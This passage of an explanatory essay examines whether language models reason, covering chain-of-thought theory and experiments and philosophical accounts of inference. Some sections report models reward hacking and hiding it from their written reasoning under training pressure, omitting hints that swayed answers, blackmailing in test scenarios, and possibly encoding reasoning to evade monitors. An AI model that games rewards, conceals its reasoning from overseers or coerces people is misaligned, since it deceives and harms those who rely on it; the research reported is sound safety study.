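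Suppose a courier firm keeps two logs. One records snow and whether the van was late, and the other records whether the van was late and whether the customer complained. Nobody has recorded snow and complaints together. Let A be snow, B a late van and C a complaint. If snow affects complaints only by delaying the van, then

P(C | A) = Σ over B of P(C | B) × P(B | A)

where the sum covers both a late van and a punctual one. If P(B | A) = 0.8, P(C | B) = 0.9 and P(C | not B) = 0.2, the chance of a complaint on a snowy day is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The calculation would go wrong if snow also put customers in a bad mood, because B would then no longer carry the whole influence of A on C.

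Prystawski and colleagues proved that a "reasoning gap" exists for variables arranged in a chain, when the learner only ever sees neighbouring pairs. Their ideal learner minimises its prediction error plus a penalty that pulls its estimates towards treating all values as equally likely. For any two variables that are not neighbours,

|average step-by-step estimate − truth|² < |direct estimate − truth|²

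In the proof, the learner's estimate for neighbouring variables is a mixture of the true probability and an even split, while its estimate for variables it has never seen together is just the even split. In the courier example, the direct estimate would therefore be 0.5. If each learned link were 90% true probability and 10% even split, chaining the links would give about 0.72, much closer to 0.76.

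To test this in real transformers, the researchers generated networks of 100 yes-or-no variables and kept the ten in which distant variables were most strongly related. For each network, they trained a small language model from scratch on a million samples. A typical sample listed the values of one variable and its near neighbours. 25 pairs of related variables never appeared together in a sample, and the models then had to estimate the probability of one variable in each of these pairs given the other.

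The models were significantly more accurate when they first generated values for the variables in between. They did nearly as well when they chose the intermediate variables themselves as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones, but irrelevant variables didn't help. The benefit disappeared when each training sample contained almost all the variables or when the samples grouped variables that had little influence on each other. Direct estimates were already nearly perfect for related pairs that the models had seen together.

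A model that trained on local samples and then wrote out intermediate steps also needed less training. A model that predicted directly needed more than three times as much to reach the same accuracy, even though its training data included the pairs in question.

The experiment strongly supports the theory for yes-or-no variables, but the trained models didn't fully match the theorem. Given an unfamiliar pair, they fell back on how common each value was overall rather than on an even split, and Prystawski and colleagues don't explain why.

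Locality also can't be the only reason that steps help. In the protein test by Filbry and colleagues, writing out steps before answering helped greatly even though the prompt supplied every probability, so the models didn't have to link information from separate parts of their training.

### What steps let a transformer compute

A second explanation is that written steps give the model more computing power. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of successive operations before it produces a token. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) states that the network's depth limits the number of successive operations when there are no written steps, but that the number can grow to T with T steps.

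If someone swaps five cups hundreds of times, finding the final order requires tracking the cups through every swap. A transformer that writes intermediate steps can record the order after each swap and continue from there, so the text works as memory.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much is gained from different numbers of steps. They compared transformers with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If TIME(t) is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t operations, and CoT(t) the set that a transformer can solve with about t written tokens, then for inputs of length n

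TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), up to logarithmic factors.

The left side means that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token per operation. The right side limits the gain, since a Turing machine can also imitate the transformer. The square appears because each new token can draw on all the tokens before it.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
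|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which many simple processors can solve side by side in a fixed number of rounds |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and still not whether a route exists through a map of one-way streets |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can, such as tracking the five cups |
| A power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P, which ordinary algorithms can solve in polynomial time |

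The claim that the weaker transformers cannot solve the cup and one-way street problems depends on conjectures that most complexity theorists accept. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) adds that transformers can simulate any Turing machine with no limit on the number of steps.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) shows that even a small increase in the number of steps makes more problems solvable. For any reasonable number of steps r(n) that is at least n, some problem is solvable with about r(n)^1.01 steps but not with about r(n). Merrill and Sabharwal's comparison alone shows only that n⁹ steps achieve more than n. The paper sharpens that result by adding blank symbols to the input. It proves that if one small increase in the exponent gained nothing, the next would gain nothing either, and so on up to the large increase, which would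 contradict Merrill and Sabharwal's comparison.

These results describe what a transformer could do with ideal internal values. They don't show that training finds those values, and the proofs use a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. The results also don't specify what the written tokens look like. A transformer could record the order of the cups in plain English or in a code that no reader would recognise.

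### Training on traces from the wrong maze

If steps help because they describe a sound method, training on nonsensical steps should make a model perform worse. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They solved each maze with A\*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. The steps formed a trace, which logged every cell that A\* added to its list of cells to explore or finished with, so a program could check each line of any trace a model wrote.

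The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. For one model, the training data contained only mazes and solutions. For another, it also included the correct A\* trace for each maze. For a third, it included the correct solution but a "swapped" trace from a different maze with a different start and goal. The researchers used two kinds of maze for training and tested all the models on caves, an open layout carved out by a random walk.

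| Training mazes | Traces in training | Solved, same kind of maze | Valid traces among those solved | Solved, caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | None | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Corridors without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Corridors without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0.0% | 95.4% |

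Having a trace affected accuracy much more than whether the trace was correct. When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed correct and swapped traces in one training set, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They concluded that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning.

They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. The model trained on correct traces for randomly placed walls improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The swapped-trace model for corridors reached 99.5% without ever writing a valid trace.

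This is good evidence that a trace can help without describing how to solve the problem. It doesn't show that the correctly trained models' traces contributed nothing to their answers. On corridors, 97.7% of the solved mazes came with a valid trace, which is a high rate given that one bad line makes a trace invalid. In a separate test on corridors, the agreement between correct solutions and valid traces fell from 87.9% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 51.8% on the hardest.

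A model trained from scratch on maze logs also learns what their tokens mean only from that training, whereas a large language model has already been trained on billions of other sentences containing the words in its chain of thought. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results after further training an existing 8-billion-parameter model, but they note that these results are harder to interpret because the model's earlier training is unknown.

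### Dots instead of words

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) replaced meaningful intermediate steps with dots. Their main task gives a model a list of two-digit items and asks whether any three have first digits that sum to a multiple of 10 and second digits that do too. The list 01, 10, 73, 27 qualifies because the last three items sum to 10 in each digit. A small transformer failed on long lists when it had to answer immediately, even after five times as much training. When it could produce a row of dots first, it reached 100% accuracy. It reached 94% with dots on a second task, which used pairs instead of triples and disguised the input.

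The dots help because the network processes every position in the text, even one that holds only a dot. It processes the dots in parallel. At each one, it can add one pair of items and, in a later layer, look for a third item that completes the sum. The last position then collects the results. But a dot is the same token whatever the network computed there, so it can't pass a result back to the first layer, as a written word can. Pfau and colleagues show that a transformer with any polynomial number of dots stays within TC⁰, so dots can't replace words on a task like tracking the cups.

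The small transformer also had to learn to use the dots from examples whose written steps broke the problem into independent parts. Training it on ordinary chains of thought, where later steps depend on earlier ones, didn't work. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with dots than without them.

Newer models do benefit from filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, inserted filler between the question and the answer for two large open models. On systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally, scrambled sequences helped less, and filler before the question didn't help. Filler also accounts for part of Greenblatt's results. According to Brauer and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro reached its 34% on three-hop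 questions with 300 counting tokens, and scored 18% without them.

If reasoning means writing intermediate steps before an answer, a model that prints dots and then the right answer meets the definition, provided dots count as steps. Excluding dots requires a further condition on what the steps contain. Some of the benefit of a long chain of thought may come from its length, and comparing accuracy with and without steps can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

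### Which steps affect the answer

Another way to study a chain of thought is to change part of it and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early work in which researchers cut Claude models' chains short, inserted mistakes and reworded the text. The effect depended on the model, the task and the structure of the chain.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores individual steps by how much they causally contribute to the answer. It finds that a small subset of steps influences the result, with "decorative" steps in between. The paper describes its method as approximate and able to miss some causal routes. According to Quanta Magazine, 30% to 60% of the steps that open reasoning models wrote on mathematics questions had minimal causal impact, and removing half of them barely lowered performance.

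If someone deletes a reasoning step and the model writes it again two lines later, the answer won't change, even if the step is essential. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore have the model continue many times from the same point and compare the range of outcomes. They found that inserting text the model would not have written itself had small and unstable effects in decision-making tasks, so editing experiments may underestimate how much the steps affect the answer.

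*Thought Anchors* (2025) also uses resampling, on two smaller models trained on R1's output. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty changed the distribution of answers more than sentences that carried out a calculation or recalled a fact. This is plausible if the chain of thought organises the work, because a decision to try a different method affects everything after it, while a wrong multiplication is easy to redo.

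But a sentence can look like an important reason and have little influence on what the model does. Macar and colleagues used resampling on test scenarios in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation had only a small causal effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone, although a reader would naturally take them as the motive.

### Influences the text leaves out

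A chain of thought can also be unfaithful by omitting something that affected the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. If a model gave a different answer without the hint and switched to the hinted answer with it, the hint must have played a part, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary of the results, the hint appeared in the chain of thought less than 20% of the time in many settings, but considerably more often in others.

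Reasoning models aren't necessarily less faithful than others. *Lie to Me* describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that study used only hints that appealed to the user's opinion. And when the written reasoning omits a hint, the rest of the text can still be relevant, just as a student who glances at a neighbour's answer and then works towards it may still rely on the working.

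Training can make a model omit more from its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google measured the effect on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

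In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the written reasoning is the likely cause of the decline. Before that pressure took effect, the written reasoning mentioned nearly 89% of the hacks. It was informative about what the model was doing, but nothing guaranteed that it would remain so.

### The dispute over "thinking"

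Kambhampati and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from such evidence in a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They argue that researchers should stop calling intermediate tokens "reasoning" or "thinking", and they prefer the neutral term "derivational trace". They consider the question of resemblance to human thought too vague to settle. They ask instead whether the prompt and the trace lead to the solution by steps that a reader can check, and say that researchers who did check have found the logic lacking.

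Their case centers on the maze experiments, but they also cite other results. When their group trained existing models to answer questions, incorrect traces paired with right answers gave better results than correct traces. In another study, R1's long, meandering traces were the most useful for training another model, but human participants rated them lowest for clarity. A third study found that people were more likely to accept an answer they couldn't verify, even when it was wrong, if they also saw the trace or a summary of it.

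DeepSeek took the growth of R1's traces during training as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Kambhampati and colleagues also reject the idea that a longer trace means more effort. They argue that R1's training divides the final reward equally among all the tokens, which itself favours long responses. In their maze experiments, a model trained on complicated mazes often produced extremely long traces for an empty grid, where A\* would need hardly any search.

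As an alternative, they suggest that a trace works like an addition to the prompt. For a task T there may be some extra text PA that makes a correct solution more likely:

P(model solves T, given T + PA) > P(model solves T, given T alone)

Training then teaches the model to produce useful additions for itself, which don't have to make sense to anyone. Kambhampati, who calls what the models do "approximate retrieval", told Quanta Magazine that this is like mumbling words to jog one's memory. The idea is compatible with everything in this section, partly because it is so broad that even a valid proof written before the answer would count as an addition that makes the answer more likely. The paper presents the idea as speculative.

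One reply is that some steps do matter causally, as *Thought Anchors* found. This is largely compatible with the position of Kambhampati and colleagues, who object to treating the text as an explanation for users but explicitly exempt research into how the tokens help the model itself. A planning sentence can shift the answer without being a true account of why the model chose that answer.

Tasks that are too hard to do without written steps provide a better reply. Brauer and colleagues describe an argument by Scott Emmons and others that when a model needs its chain of thought to succeed, it struggles to hide what it is doing from a monitor that reads the text, unless it gets substantial help. The theory of computing power supports this argument. On a long serial problem that the network can't solve in its layers, the written tokens have to carry intermediate results, which a string of dots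 can't do. Most hint experiments don't test this case, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything. However, the tokens could carry the results in a private code. Models probably start out using plain language because they were trained on human text, but rewarding only right answers gives them no reason to keep using it.

Kambhampati and colleagues expect that drift. They accept that traces sometimes read like sound reasoning, but say this may be accidental and could fade as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. R1-Zero, an early version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, mixed English and Chinese in its traces. DeepSeek corrected this by adding training on readable examples, and accuracy fell as a result, according to the position paper. Google's comparison run is modest evidence against the drift, because the model kept mentioning its hacks when training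 did not directly optimize its thoughts.

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck rejects the sceptical view. Quanta Magazine asked him whether the company's solution to the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, had relied on anything beyond the model's own chain of thought, such as the proof checker Lean. Bubeck replied that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and that anyone could read the chain of thought because OpenAI had released it. But OpenAI had released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another of its models.

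A solution to an open problem is strong evidence that the whole process works, and it would be hard to explain if the text added only length. But a rewritten summary can't show which of the original steps the answer depended on. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models private, so outside researchers have run the swapping, deletion and resampling experiments mostly on smaller or open models. Researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine acknowledged that the failures they found in those models may not carry over to the strongest systems.

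## Reasoning as drawing a conclusion for a reason

A student can copy out a valid proof without seeing why any of its steps follow. In that case, the steps aren't the student's reasons for believing the theorem. Many philosophers therefore reserve "inference" or "reasoning" for cases where a thinker accepts a conclusion *because of* the premises. They disagree about what "because of" requires beyond the premises causing the thinker to accept the conclusion.

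### The taking condition

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. The earlier beliefs cause the new one, but one thought can cause another without any inference. For example, whenever a gloomy person thinks "I am having so much fun", they then think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The second thought depends on what the first one means, but the person doesn't treat the fun as evidence of the suffering.

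Boghossian's "taking condition" is meant to separate the two cases. To infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. The premises don't actually have to support it, so bad inferences still count.

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, explains that the condition matters because an inference makes the premises the thinker's basis for the conclusion. Other people can then judge whether that basis is good and hold the thinker responsible for reasoning well or badly. Digestion can also go well or badly, but nobody blames a person for it, because people don't control their digestion.

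Boghossian excludes machines on these grounds, since people hold at most a machine's designers, builders or users responsible for its "inferences". By this standard, the courier's rule program doesn't infer anything, although its deduction is flawless. But people could change whom they hold responsible while the machine stayed the same. The requirement of control is a better reason to exclude machines, but showing that no machine could meet it would take a separate argument.

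The condition may also demand too much of humans. A child playing hide-and-seek sees a friend's bicycle leaning against a tree and decides that the friend must be hiding somewhere else. The child probably has no explicit thought about premises and support. Boghossian replies that people can tacitly take premises to support a conclusion, just as an experienced user's grasp of how to unlock a phone guides their fingers while they think about something else.

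### The Tortoise's regress

The main objection goes back to Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but does not yet accept the conclusion (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles therefore gets it to accept (C) that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise still does not accept Z, so Achilles has to add (D) that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The same problem arises with each premise he adds, so the list grows without end and the Tortoise never reaches Z.

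Taking the premises to support the conclusion may lead to the same regress as C. If the taking is a further belief, the thinker has to get from the premises and that belief to the conclusion, which looks like another inference that needs its own taking.

Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, shows that the problem arises whatever the thinker takes to be true. If it is something general, such as "steps of this kind are allowed", the thinker has to infer that the present step is of this kind. If it is something specific, such as "last night's rain supports the conclusion that the streets are wet", the thinker can't have stored it in advance for every inference, because people can make an unlimited number of them. They would have to work it out from something more general, which is another inference. Making the process unconscious doesn't help, because no part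 of the brain can complete an infinite series of steps.

In the 2018 paper, Boghossian proposes that two steps in reasoning need no further inference. When the premises are simple, thinkers have a direct intellectual impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. They can then act on that impression without another inference, just as a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand whenever the ball comes to the left does so without deducing each stroke from the general intention.

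This probably stops the regress, but it raises a problem that Wright had already pointed out. If a mental state can guide a thinker rationally without a further taking, then some rational steps don't require a taking, and it is unclear why inference couldn't be one of them.

### Accounts that require less

Wright would drop the condition. On his "Simple Proposal", someone infers a conclusion from some premises if they accept the premises and come to accept the conclusion for the reason that they accept the premises. He compares this with ordinary action, such as a woman walking to the kitchen because she wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge. Her desire and belief fully explain the walk, and she doesn't also need to think that they justify it. Wright admits that he has no analysis of what it is to act for a reason. His proposal also has trouble with people who habitually reason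 badly, for instance from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it didn't rain" to "the streets aren't wet". Smithies also rejects the condition in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, arguing that it can't explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily gain by inference.

In *Comments on Boghossian*, John Broome (2012) keeps a form of taking but explains it through rule-following. He contrasts answering "125" when asked for 68 + 57 with answering "125" when asked for any number at random. In the first case, the answer seems right to the person who gives it. This seeming involves recognizing that the answer could be wrong and being ready to give it up if a check came out differently; it is not a feeling. For Broome, following a rule means acting on a disposition to respond in a certain way and to have that response seem right. With beliefs, having this disposition amounts to implicitly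 taking the premises to support the conclusion.

A rule also needs a standard that a particular answer can fail to meet. Broome (2016), in *Responses*, bases this standard on what the person would do over several attempts. Someone who adds up a long column of numbers may get a wrong total that seems right. The right total, by that person's own rule, is the one they would get most often if they repeated the sum. Philip Pettit objects in *Broome on reasoning and rule-following* that this doesn't solve the problem, raised by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Saul Kripke, of what determines which rule someone is following. Broome replies that he is explaining what makes a process reasoning, not what makes it correct.

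Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), in *Inferential transitions*, set an even weaker requirement. In a "bare inferential transition", a rule built into the mind takes the thinker from one structured thought to another because of the thoughts' form. One such rule leads from "X is F" and "if X is F, then X is G" to "X is G", whatever X, F and G stand for. The thinker doesn't have to be aware of the rule, and the rule can be a bad one. A "rich" transition is one the thinker would also endorse. The courier's rule program has the right kind of rule, so whether it makes bare transitions depends mainly on whether its stored sentences count as thoughts.

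Hlobil (2014), in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*, thinks all such accounts should also explain why it is very odd to say "It rained last night, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think they are wet." The taking condition explains this easily, because the speaker denies the support that "so" implies. The oddness is harder to explain without the condition.

### Giving reasons to other people

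Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), treat most inference as automatic and reserve "reasoning" for producing and evaluating arguments. *Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory* describes reasoning as a mechanism for representing whether a premise is a good reason to accept a conclusion. A clerk who glances at a big box and expects it to be insured is making an inference, and starts to reason when a colleague doubts that expectation and asks why. So Mercier and Sperber can accept something like taking as a condition on reasoning without requiring it for every inference.

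They hypothesize that reasoning evolved for argument, which would explain why it often fails to improve the beliefs and decisions of people who reason alone. In a 2016 review, Mercier emphasizes an asymmetry between producing arguments and evaluating them. The more a group disagrees, the more its members evaluate one another's arguments rather than just produce their own, and the better the results tend to be.

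The philosopher Robert Brandom gives other people an even larger role. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he explains reasoning through commitments and entitlements. A clerk who says "Ana's parcel weighs 12 kg" is committed to whatever follows, including that the parcel is insured, whether or not the clerk has noticed. The clerk also needs to be entitled to the claim, for instance by having weighed the parcel. If a colleague shows that the scales are faulty, the clerk loses that entitlement and must find other grounds or withdraw the claim. Each speaker keeps track of what the others are committed and entitled to.

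Brandom contrasts a speaker with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot responds to red things as reliably as a person does, but it doesn't treat "That's red" as a reason to conclude anything else, such as that the thing is coloured. Brandom's account depends on how a speaker uses a claim when giving and asking for reasons, so it doesn't need a separate inner act of taking.

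### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, apply ideas about inference directly to a language model:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT does not think.

The argument is valid because its premises imply that if ChatGPT thinks, it is both rational and not rational. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) report in *How LLMs Might Think* that Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct, meaning that the premises entail or confirm the conclusions.

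They argue for premise 2 by saying that any beliefs ChatGPT started from would be about statistical patterns in English words. They hold that facts about text, such as the fact that "Paris" often follows "the capital of France is", don't entail or confirm conclusions about France. If the conclusions were also about words, the inferences could be correct, but the model would learn nothing about the world from them. This premise is open to doubt, because someone who finds the same sentence in a hundred guidebooks has good evidence about France, provided they also believe that guidebooks are generally reliable. Premise 2 therefore requires that the model have no belief that connects text to the world.

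Stoljar and Zhang support premise 1 by imagining a supposed thinker that *never* responds correctly to its evidence. They say it would be better to conclude that it isn't a thinker at all. They allow for ordinary human errors, so the premise only requires thinkers to be rational by and large.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject premise 1. They argue that being irrational means making incorrect inferences, which are still inferences, and that making inferences is thinking. A teacher who marks a student's inference as wrong doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. Gottlieb and colleagues also show that Boghossian's account and the theory of bare transitions both allow bad inferences.

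The reply works for a thinker who is often wrong, but less well for one who is always wrong. Wright argues that beings who consistently failed to act on their supposed beliefs and desires would give us no grounds for saying they had any. The same may be true of a system whose supposed beliefs never support one another. Gottlieb and colleagues assume that the system is already making inferences, but when it always fails, whether it makes any is the point in dispute.

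They believe that if language models think, they probably do so only by association, in the way that "Paris" brings "France" to mind. Under their proposed test, a mental transition is probably associative if the only things that change it directly are extinction (repeated exposure to one thing without the other) and counterconditioning (attaching the opposite value to it). Reasons don't remove an association. For example, someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel sick at the smell of it for years, even after learning that poison caused the vomiting.

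Gottlieb and colleagues then consider ways of changing a model's behaviour. Further training on new text resembles extinction, since a model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" stops doing so after training on enough text where other words follow "sleep". Fine-tuning with human ratings resembles counterconditioning, because low scores make a response less likely. They argue that adjusting the randomness of the output doesn't target any particular transition between words.

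Conversation is the difficult case. A user can tell a model that Baltimore is not in Texas, and the model will stop calling it the capital of Texas. Gottlieb and colleagues also grant that a model doesn't seem to be doing much like associative learning when it sees 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7 and correctly continues 4 → 9. But they say that thinkers can only act on reasons they believe, and that a model's beliefs would be stored in its weights (its adjustable values), which a conversation leaves unchanged. On their view, then, the user's remark can't be the model's reason for anything.

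This is the weakest part of the case. A person with severe amnesia can follow an argument and change their mind, even if they forget the conversation within an hour. Gottlieb and colleagues count momentary judgments as thoughts, along with lasting beliefs, and a conversation does change a model's temporary internal activity. If that activity can include judgments, the model might respond to reasons within a conversation. Their test also depends on a distinction between association and inference. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, whose theory they discuss, treats inference as a refined form of association. On his theory, an associative mind could still reason.

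### Simulated reasoning

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that models can reason without understanding. They define reasoning as solving problems or producing new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and say that this can be purely behavioural. Reasoning models imitate a person thinking aloud, then use what they have written to test approaches and correct mistakes. People also learn to reason by imitating others, and often use methods whose principles they don't understand. Kempt and Lavie accept that simulated reasoning covers only part of what people do. It is brittle and lacks common sense, and one wrong step can spoil the answer.

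The conclusion follows almost immediately from their definition, but this depends heavily on what counts as an intellectual capacity, since the lookup program also solves problems. The title makes a more general claim, and simulations don't always have the properties of what they simulate. The philosopher John Searle observed in 1980 that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave them drenched. But a program that simulates an abacus does add, even though it moves no beads.

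Whether simulating a process also carries it out depends on what defines the process. A storm consists of moving air and water, which the simulation only describes. Addition is defined by how the result relates to the inputs, and the simulated abacus reproduces that relation. Deduction and Bayesian updating are like addition, so a program that carries out every step of a deduction has performed that deduction. Reasoning as Broome defines it might also be like addition, because he takes seeming right to consist of dispositions rather than feelings. Reasoning as Boghossian defines it is less like addition, because a program could simulate a responsible person without being responsible for anything.

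It also matters whether the program simulates reasoning or only the written record of it. An actor playing a mathematician can write a memorized proof on a blackboard without proving anything. Kempt and Lavie describe models as simulating the way a person puts reasoning into words, which could mean either kind of simulation. When a model multiplies two long numbers and uses each written digit to get the next, the writing is part of the calculation. If it would have given the same answer whatever it wrote, the text is more like the actor's proof. Experiments on chains of thought have found some steps that affect the answer and others that hardly do, so Kempt and Lavie's claim is probably true of some outputs and false of others.

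### Taking a premise away

The accounts differ in what would count as evidence that a system reasons.

| Account | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Boghossian | The system treats its premises as support, and controls the step well enough to be responsible for it |
| Wright | Accepting the premises fully explains why it accepts the conclusion |
| Broome | It treats its answer as open to checking, and repeated attempts settle on one answer |
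| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | It applies the same rule to any subject, apart from slips |
| Mercier and Sperber | It can judge whether a premise is a good reason, including in other people's arguments |
| Brandom | It accepts the consequences of its claims, and defends or withdraws them when challenged |
| Kempt and Lavie | It works through new problems and corrects itself |

Removing a premise is a useful test for most of these accounts. If a clerk believes that Ana's parcel is insured only because it weighs 12 kg, the clerk should give up that belief on learning that the scales are faulty. Failing the test isn't decisive, because the clerk might have a second reason, and people often keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false, as Harman discusses in *Change in View*. Passing isn't decisive either, because the rule program would also stop printing "insured" if someone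 deleted the weight, and Boghossian would want to know why it stopped.

Asking a reasoner which premise it based its conclusion on provides different evidence. Wright thinks that what people say about their reasons is very good evidence of what those reasons are, but that saying something is their reason doesn't make it so. This evidence is weaker for language models, because their chains of thought sometimes leave out a hint that changed the answer.

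ProLong, the test of long deductions in Prolog, comes close to combining the two tests. GPT-5.5 often rejected a broken proof without identifying the missing fact. But the model received the intact and broken versions as separate questions, so it never had to withdraw a conclusion it had already drawn.

Betz and Richardson studied changes of belief more directly, using T5 language models trained on artificial texts they had designed. They developed a way to determine the models' degrees of belief and measured how far these departed from the rules of logic and probability. They argue that such models can rationally revise their beliefs when they receive new evidence. One would expect this of a system that responds to reasons. The results fit Wright's or Broome's account, but they do not show that the models meet the taking condition, because the measurements concern the beliefs and not how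 the model got from one to another.

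## Whether statistical pattern completion counts

Because a language model learns by predicting the next token, critics say that everything it writes is pattern completion, meaning text that regularities in its training data make likely. If a model is given the courier's rule and the weight of Ana's parcel and prints "insured", they would say it does so because similar text usually continues that way. This objection applies to right answers as much as wrong ones, so showing that a model solves more problems can't answer it.

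### Language models as Markov kernels

Højer states the objection mathematically. A language model has a fixed vocabulary and reads a limited number of tokens at a time, called its context. It is therefore a function κ that, given a context x, assigns a probability κ(y | x) to every possible next token y. Such a function is called a Markov kernel. If the context is the courier's rule, the weight and the words "Ana's parcel is", κ might give "insured" a probability of 0.97.

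If a model were logical, κ would have certain regularities, and Højer defines two measures of how far it falls short of them. The first is sensitivity to changes that preserve the logic of a text, such as stating the weight before the rule. For a set T of such changes,

TV(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε_T for every change t in T.

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of tokens. Suppose the model gives "insured" a probability of 0.97 and "uninsured" 0.03, and these become 0.90 and 0.10 when the weight comes first. The distance is 0.07, so ε_T is at least 0.07.

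The second measure is failure to apply a rule of inference r:

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ_r whenever y follows from x by r.

With a probability of 0.97 for "insured", δ_r is at least 0.03. The courier's rule program would score zero on both measures. A program that always printed "unknown" would have a perfect ε_T and the worst possible δ_r, so a model needs to do well on both. δ_r makes sense only when the prompt is a question about one particular conclusion. If two conclusions follow from x by the same rule, κ can't give both more than half the probability, so δ_r is at least 0.5 even for a perfect reasoner.

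Højer argues that nothing in training forces either number to zero. Training adjusts κ to match the frequencies in a body of text, so a model that behaves logically has picked up a regularity of the text, which may not hold in the next context. Højer adds that even good scores would show only that κ is stable, not that the model reasons.

### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, makes a similar argument in terms of memory. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, and Kambhampati calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". By this count, GPT-3.5 was roughly a 3,001-gram model. A database returns a stored record exactly, whereas a language model builds a likely continuation word by word and may blend many texts. Kambhampati calls this "universal approximate retrieval". It would explain why models can write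 things nobody has written before, and why they can't be relied on to repeat a fact from their training data.

The evidence came from planning problems, such as working out how to restack a set of blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the block problems. When Kambhampati's group disguised the names of the objects and actions, its performance fell steeply, although ordinary planning software has no trouble with such changes. The argument doesn't depend on the score of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Kambhampati holds that finding a shortcut is not reasoning unless one can also establish from first principles that the hunch is correct. For example, someone who has already heard the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" can give a clever answer without working anything out.

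According to Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati has since placed approximate retrieval "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. On this account, a reasoning model absorbs many examples of what steps look like and combines them into a plausible result. It works up to an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps it can follow. Newer models have extended this limit unevenly.

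It's unclear how much the word "retrieval" covers. No text contained a solution to the unit distance problem before OpenAI's model found one, so the model cannot have retrieved it whole. Combining familiar steps into a new proof also comes close to Bottou's definition of reasoning as recombining earlier knowledge. In 2024 Kambhampati said that even if further training made models better at planning, it would only turn planning into retrieval. If every improvement from training counts as retrieval, no test score can count against the claim that models only retrieve. The inference horizon is more useful because it predicts where models should fail.

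### Does the argument prove too much?

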